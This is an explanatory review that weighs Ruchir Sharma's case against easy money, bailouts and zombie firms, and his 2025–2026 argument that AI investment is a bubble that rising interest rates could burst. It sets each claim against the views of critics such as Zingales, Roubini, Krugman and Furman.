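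In the best-known estimate of the harm, *The rise of zombie firms* (2018), Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements calculated that each extra percentage point in the zombie share lowers productivity growth by about 0.3 points. At that rate, the rise Sharma cites, from 2% to 19%, would have cut growth by five points a year, which is more than America ever had to lose, so the estimate can't hold over such a range. Some of the link probably also runs the other way, because slumps turn healthy firms into zombies. Zombies may well explain part of the productivity slowdown, but nobody has shown that they explain most of it.

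### Do central banks set low rates or follow them?

Sharma treats low interest rates as a choice by central banks. The main rival view is "secular stagnation", Lawrence Summers' 2013 diagnosis of the weak recovery, which Cascade PBS (2020) revisited during the pandemic. On this view, the interest rate balances what people want to save with what firms want to invest. Ageing workers save more for retirement, the rich save more of their income than the poor, and software companies need fewer factories, so the balancing rate falls. If a central bank keeps rates above that level, it causes unemployment and falling prices.

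If the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had held rates far below the balancing level in the 2010s, spending should have outrun supply and made prices rise faster, but inflation did not accelerate. Madowitz (2026), in *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates*, writes that experts now widely agree the Fed created too little inflation in those years. Long-term rates had also been falling across the rich world since the 1980s, well before quantitative easing.

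Sharma answers that the inflation appeared in share and house prices, and that central banks should watch those as closely as food prices. But asset prices would rise whether the central bank forced rates down or followed a fall in the balancing rate, so they can't show which happened. His own account of falling birth rates gives one reason for the balancing rate to fall. His argument is stronger for the period after 2020, when the largest stimulus on record preceded inflation of 9% in the United States, although disrupted supply chains and an energy shock contributed.

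### Inequality and monopoly

Easy money explains the growth of fortunes better than it explains the gap in pay. The share of US income going to the top 1% climbed steeply in the 1980s, when interest rates after inflation were unusually high. The decline of unions fits that timing better, since membership fell from 20% of US workers in 1983 to 10% in 2023. Market power may be another cause. Sharma told McKinsey that pay gaps now grow mainly between companies, with everyone at a "superstar" firm earning more than similar workers elsewhere.

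Sharma attributes the rise of such firms partly to cheap credit. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, disputed this when they met on the podcast. He said Walmart came to dominate American retailing when money was not easy, because it had better logistics, and that a fall in rates should most help small firms that previously couldn't borrow at all. Zingales blamed technology and regulators' failure to stop mergers, though he accepted that easy money may keep inefficient firms in business and that regulation weighs more heavily on small ones. Sharma replied that even coffin-making and brewing have consolidated, so technology can't be the only cause. That is a fair objection to the technology explanation, but lax merger control would explain consolidation in those industries just as well as cheap credit does.

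### Do rescues cost more growth than they save?

In the earlier example, closing the weak firm helps only if a newcomer takes over its buildings and staff. In a panic there may be no newcomer, because banks stop lending even to good firms. The economy then loses the old firm's $4 million and gains nothing. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Fed in 2008, argued in a 2018 paper that the slump might have been much shallower without the financial panic, as Business Standard reported. US output fell by about 4% in that recession and by more than a quarter after 1929, when the government let thousands of banks fail. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in 2020 but was back below 4% by the end of 2021.

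As evidence that rescues harm the economy, Sharma points to weaker recoveries. In the book extract *An idea derailed!*, he reports that US growth during recoveries fell from over 7% a year in the late 19th and early 20th centuries to just over 3% after 1980 and under 2% from 2009 to 2020. But he also reports that America spent half of the late 19th century in recession and only a tenth of the years since 1980, so much of the earlier fast growth was a rebound from deep slumps. Counting recessions as well as recoveries, income per head grew by a little under 2% a year from 1870 to 1913 and about 2% from 1980 to 2007. The weak 2010s support his argument, but the longer comparison offers little evidence that harsher recessions make a country richer.

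Despite his rhetoric, Sharma said on the podcast that the 2008 rescue may have been justified by the time it came, and that the mistake was to continue quantitative easing for years afterwards. His case is strongest against the smaller rescues. Rajan and Zingales (2023), in *Riskless Capitalism*, estimated that without the guarantee, Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors would have lost about 10% of their money. Roku, a maker of streaming devices with more than $450 million there, would have lost about $45 million, a painful loss but not one that would cause a depression. The danger was that depositors elsewhere would run too. Metrick and Schmelzing (2023), in *The March 2023 bank interventions in long-run context*, found that most past episodes with the same pattern of interventions had grown into system-wide banking distress.

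Paul Mattick, a Marxist writer, accepts much of Sharma's description but thinks he reduces the cause to a failure of nerve. In The Brooklyn Rail's *Make Capitalism Great Again?* (2024), Mattick argues that governments avoid depressions because the last one brought mass unemployment, political turmoil and a world war. Zingales suggests, more practically, that the state protect workers directly so that owners can't use them as "human shields" when asking for a bailout. This would mean a stronger welfare state, and Sharma didn't take up the idea.

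Other reviewers' opinions roughly followed their outlooks. The Daily Economy's *Interventions, Easy Money Run Amok* called his proposed fix "compelling and persuasive", while Publishers Weekly's *What Went Wrong with Capitalism* called the book "unpersuasive". Tarkka thought the evidence shamelessly selective and the policies unrealistic, but considered the book useful for mainstream economists to test their arguments against. Summers and Robert Rubin, former Treasury secretaries whose 1990s bailouts Sharma criticizes, wrote favorable blurbs.

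### The case for higher rates in 2026

Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, also wrote a blurb, summing up the book's message as "Try capitalism, the real kind", according to the agency Simon Speakers. Warsh had criticized quantitative easing for years but began to favour lower rates in 2025, as he emerged as a candidate to run the Fed, according to The Washington Times (2026). In June 2026, in the week of Warsh's first meeting as chair, Sharma urged him to raise rates.

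In *The populist case for ending easy money now*, Sharma (2026) pointed out that the economy had been near full employment for 55 months and that inflation had missed the Fed's 2% target for 63 months. Consumer prices had risen 30% since the decade began, which hurts the poor and middle class most. Interest rates were close to zero after inflation, and asset prices were "running wild". Warsh expected AI to hold prices down by raising productivity. Sharma agreed that this might happen eventually, but said that for now AI spending was pushing up the price of electricity and computer chips.

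This time many economists agreed with him. The Economist said in *US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh in trouble amid labour market* that conditions called for tighter money, since employers had added an average of 188,000 jobs a month from March to May. Klein (2026), in *The Case for Higher U.S. Rates*, called the earlier leaning towards cuts a mistake. The best argument for waiting was that higher interest rates can't produce more oil. War with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed petrol from under $3 to over $4.50 a gallon, according to *Warsh Would Be Wise to Listen to Fed Dissenters* (Brainard, 2026). Sharma replied that there is always some shock to blame, which is hard to dismiss after five years of missed targets.

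In late August, Warsh signalled that interest rates were more likely to rise than fall next, according to Haver Analytics' *The age of abundance is over* (2026). Growth had slowed and unemployment had gradually risen by then, so raising rates would carry more of the risk that Sharma says central banks have become too afraid to take.

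## Is AI investment a bubble? Sharma's case and the case against it

Sharma expects higher interest rates to do the most damage in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. He ranks AI among the most transformative technologies of the past century, but he thinks its promise has led investors to pay more for AI companies, and the companies to spend more on data centres, than future profits can justify. His critics mostly accept that prices are high, but they think AI may earn enough to support them, or doubt that anyone can tell in advance whether it will.

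### How his view developed

In 2023 Sharma worried about monopoly, and in a column listed on his website he called it dysfunctional that firms such as Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, should dominate a second wave of innovation. He turned to share prices in December 2024 with "The Mother of All Bubbles", which Ma (2024) reported for Fortune in *‘The mother of all bubbles’ in the U.S. is sucking money away*. At the time, US companies made up about 70% of the leading global share index, while America produced 27% of the world's output. That gap is weaker evidence of a bubble than it looks, because large American companies earn much of their money abroad. But the column was good investment advice, since shares outside the United States returned nearly twice as much as American ones in dollars in 2025, even though no bubble burst.

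By October 2025 Sharma was writing mainly about AI. Ma (2025) reported in *AI is becoming the ‘magic fix’ as America places ‘one big bet’* that investors were treating AI as a "magic fix" for America's debt, inflation and falling immigration because they expected it to raise productivity. In December Sharma published a test for bubbles, and in October 2026 he applied it to the world economy in a Foreign Affairs essay, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026).

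### The four O's

The test looks for overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and over-leverage, or too much debt. These were the main figures in Sharma's *The four ‘O’s that shape a bubble*, the Financial Times column of December 2025:

| Test | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Overvaluation | US tech shares up tenfold after inflation, as in past bubbles over 10 to 15 years |
| Over-ownership | 52% of US household wealth in shares, against 30% in the EU |
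| Over-investment | Tech investment above 6% of GDP, beating the record of 2000 |
| Over-leverage | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in net debt, against one of them in 2023 |

**Overvaluation.** A tenfold rise in share prices is 26% a year over ten years, or 17% a year over fifteen. Few industries manage either, but the threshold doesn't account for profits. If a company's profits also grow tenfold, its shares are no more expensive relative to earnings than before.

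Sharma also cited a study, which he did not name, showing that an industry has a more than 50% chance of crashing once it has beaten the market by more than 100% in two years. The figure matches *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, which found 40 such surges in US industries since 1926. Of these, 21 ended in a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% within two years. However, average returns after a surge were not unusually low, and prices typically rose by roughly another 30% before the crashes. Sharma has the odds right, but they are close to even, and in December 2025 he described AI shares as only "near" the threshold.

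In *Foreign Affairs*, Sharma cites a 2018 study as showing that all the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries produced bubbles. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, by Alina Sorescu and colleagues, found bubbles around 73% of 51 major innovations, with bigger bubbles around the more radical ones. That is a good reason to expect a bubble in AI, though "all" is stronger than the study's overall result.

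Newer valuations are mixed. *How Vulnerable Are US Financial Markets?* (Moyo, 2026) puts US shares in July 2026 at 42 times their average earnings over the previous ten years, close to the record. But the markets economist John Higgins found that big tech's price-earnings ratio had been falling since about October 2025 and was the lowest since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). The ratio falls when profits grow faster than prices, which is the opposite of what happens as a bubble inflates.

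**Over-ownership.** The 52% must refer to financial assets, because shares are a little over a third of what American households own once homes are included. The figure also rises automatically with share prices, so it partly repeats the first test. Investors' behaviour is better evidence. Small investors' share of trading in short-dated options, which are bets on price moves over days, grew from a third to more than half. In South Korea, the stock market's value rose from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to over $5 trillion by the following summer.

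The economist Paul Krugman doesn't see a popular mania. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation with Jason Furman and Jared Bernstein, who both advised Democratic presidents, he recalled bars showing financial news instead of sport in the late 1990s and said he saw nothing like it now. That may only mean that people now trade on their phones.

**Over-investment.** Sharma's forecast of AI spending was too low. In December 2025 he expected spending by the seven largest US tech companies to rise from $380 billion that year to over $660 billion by 2030. Ten months later he told the broadcaster DW that worldwide AI spending was more than $1 trillion (Preda, 2026, *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI*). In *More to the Story than Nvidia* (2026), Stephen Roach, a former Morgan Stanley colleague of Sharma's, cites a count of planned data centres that comes to $10 trillion by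 2032. These would take 3.6% of GDP, compared with an average of 1.1% for five earlier building booms, including canals, railways and telecoms. Roach concludes that much of the planned construction will never happen.

**Over-leverage** was the weakest of the four in 2025 and has changed most since. Roach reports that the cash flow of the leading hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centres) is turning negative in 2026, and that Alphabet's net borrowing in the first nine months of the year was over $75 billion, up from about $11 billion a year earlier. Bernstein, who thinks AI is "probably a bubble", said debt was not yet among his worries when he first wrote about it in October 2025.

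Some of the debt is hard to see. In *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News*, Baker (2026) describes how Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, bought stakes in its customers, lent them money and guaranteed their loans. If Nvidia lends a customer $10 billion to buy its chips, it records $10 billion in sales at once but loses the money later if the customer fails. This circular financing makes demand look stronger than it is. Even so, Sharma told DW that most of the companies were still fairly sound and the worst over-borrowing was by the US government.

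### Do government deficits prop up profits?

People who deny a bubble point to earnings, which rose 28% in a single quarter in 2026. Sharma replied in a column that the American "profit machine" is not much stronger than in the dotcom era. In the Foreign Affairs essay he adds that government deficits support more than half of corporate profits. He bases this on an identity that Jerome Levy and Michał Kalecki worked out separately in the early 20th century:

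Profits = investment + dividends + government deficit − household saving − trade deficit

The reasoning is that one person's spending is another's income. Wages come back to companies when workers spend them, but not when workers save them or buy imports. A government that spends more than it taxes puts extra money into the economy, and some of it ends up as profit.

In an economy with a GDP of $100, investment of $5 after depreciation, dividends of $6, a government deficit of $6, household saving of $3 and a trade deficit of $4, profits are 5 + 6 + 6 − 3 − 4 = $10. The government deficit equals 60% of profits, which is roughly how Sharma gets "over half" for the United States, where the deficit is about 6% of GDP. But dividends also equal 60% of profits, and investment equals 50%. These percentages add up to 170% because household saving and the trade deficit are subtracted, so the government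 deficit's 60% is not a share of a total. Halving the government deficit would not necessarily reduce profits to $7 either, because households would probably save less and buy fewer imports.

Deficits surely help profits in the short run, but the identity can't show by how much. It better supports Sharma's argument about AI spending. When Microsoft buys chips, Nvidia books the sale immediately, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years. The two companies' combined profits go up now, and the effect reverses if the spending slows.

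### Why 5%?

Sharma thinks bubbles need an outside trigger to burst, and he says the one constant trigger since the railways of the 19th century has been rising interest rates and tighter credit. This time he expects the trigger to come from the bond market. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that US deficits had doubled as a share of GDP since the 2010s. If lenders grow nervous, they will demand a higher yield on government bonds. Sharma sees danger if the ten-year Treasury yield rises "decisively" above 5%. The columnist Labia (2026), in *When do bond yields become too high?*, agrees that such a rise could halt AI projects.

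Companies borrow at the government's rate plus a margin for risk, so their interest costs rise with the Treasury yield. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, owes about $50 billion and loses money. Each extra percentage point would eventually cost it $500 million a year. Alphabet could easily absorb a similar increase. Higher rates would hurt the weakest borrowers first, and would hurt the largest companies mainly if those borrowers were their customers.

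In the last step, investors may sell their shares to buy bonds. Shares with a price-earnings ratio of 20 cost $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, which is an earnings yield of 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If a Treasury bond pays 5.5%, investors can earn more without the risk of owning shares. The share price would have to fall about 9%, to a ratio of about 18, for the earnings yield to reach 5.5% as well.

The comparison is rough, because profits can grow and a bond's interest can't. The exact number also fits the dotcom boom poorly, since the ten-year yield was above 5% for most of that period and above 6% when the boom peaked. Still, AI companies now depend more on borrowing than they did a year ago. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* discusses the possibility that this borrowing is itself pushing yields up, which would raise the cost of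 the boom.

### Will revenue cover the spending?

Nouriel Roubini, the economist known as "Dr Doom" for predicting the 2008 crisis, thinks the risk of an unsustainable bubble is exaggerated, though he accepts that circular financing is a valid concern (Roubini, 2026, *The AI boom is not a bubble*). He expects productivity gains from AI to raise US growth to as much as 4% a year by the end of the decade, and thinks AI's benefits could outweigh tariffs, deficits and wars by four to one, according to Bloomberg's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026). After ten years at 4%, the economy would be about a fifth larger than at 2%. That would raise profits and tax receipts, and so shrink the deficits that Sharma fears.

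It would probably raise interest rates too, since companies in a fast-growing economy compete for funds. Roubini himself lists rising bond yields among his four main risks, as 卜 reported in September in *末日博士”鲁比尼：AI并非泡沫，真正危险的是这四件事*. He and Sharma both worry about rising yields but disagree on whether growth will arrive in time.

Adoption data has since favored the optimists. In December 2025 Sharma wrote that fewer than 15% of US companies said they used AI, and that there were signs of a slowdown. By October 2026 he reported that about 30% of Americans used it, five times the rate for smartphones, the internet or electricity at the same stage, and that AI companies' revenue was three times what earlier digital technologies had earned. The first adoption figure counts companies and the second counts people, but the slowdown plainly didn't last. Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped.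 Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers, had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July.

The spending is far larger, though. If data-centre equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, each $1 trillion spent has to bring in about $260 billion a year after running costs. Spending $1 trillion a year for five years would therefore require $1.3 trillion a year. The developers' revenue understates what AI earns, because AI also improves advertising and other products at Google and Meta, but that revenue would have to keep multiplying for years. Roach reports that the Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent calculated the productivity and earnings implied by share prices and building plans, and found both unrealistically large.

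Even if customers spend that much, competition may keep profits low. Furman points out that people can easily switch from one AI model to another, and that older models are good enough for most purposes. Krugman adds that the big spenders of the dotcom era captured few of the gains. Sharma's position is similar. He told DW that historically only 2% of companies investing in such a technology create value, even when consumers benefit.

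Yet Furman won't call it a bubble. He said Tesla's shares were in one in April 2017, and they have since risen by about 2,000%. He also notes that a small chance of enormous success can justify a high price. A company valued at $1 trillion is fairly priced if it has a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $20 trillion. That reasoning can justify the price of any one AI company, but it is a poor defence of the whole industry's valuation because rivals can't all win the same prize.

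### Jobs and countries

One way for AI to pay for itself is to replace workers. Sharma doubts that voters would tolerate the 20% unemployment that some enthusiasts predict, and expects a backlash to limit the returns. There are early signs of a backlash against data centres. According to Roach, voters passed 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them in November 2026. Sharma himself expects a milder effect on work. His interview with Jacob (2026) in The New Indian Express was headlined "AI won't kill jobs, only professions".

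Sharma ranks countries by their place in the AI supply chain. The United States and China lead, followed by makers of chips and equipment such as Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Malaysia gains from data centres, Mexico from servers, and Chile and Peru from copper. Most of Europe misses out, as do India and the Philippines, whose back-office industries AI could also replace. If the boom ends, today's winners have the most to lose. South Korea and Taiwan produced 75% of emerging-market returns over a year, mostly through three chipmakers. India would have less to lose, as would Sharma's own firm, whose largest disclosed holding is in India.

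### The forecast for 2026

At the end of 2025, Sharma said that higher interest rates could end the AI boom in 2026. Rates did rise, and by late August Treasury yields were approaching levels last seen before the 2008 crisis. In a November column, *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي لن تصمد أمام ارتفاع أسعار الفائدة* (شارما, 2026), he argued that the boom would not withstand higher rates. CoreWeave's shares had fallen by more than 15% in a day in October, and its bonds had dropped to prices typical of a company in distress. When DW asked him whether this was the start of the bubble bursting, he said yes, but that it could take many months or even years.

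Shares then fell more widely. The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 10%, and the tech-heavy Nasdaq-100 was briefly down 20%. Roubini mainly blames the brief departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and also mentions Anthropic's disappointing flotation. Bond yields can't explain Nvidia's sudden rebound. Its shares lost 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, then gained 31.5% in one day when Huang returned, according to Kaul (2026), in *Jensen Huang, the Pied Piper of AI, is back*.

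So Sharma was right that rates would rise and that AI shares were fragile, but the boom had not ended by early December. Falls of 10% in the US market are common, and the market usually recovers. His forecast of an unwinding that may last years, with no single moment to mark it, is hard to prove wrong. The 5% line is easier to check, but he would have to say how far above it, and for how long, counts as "decisively".
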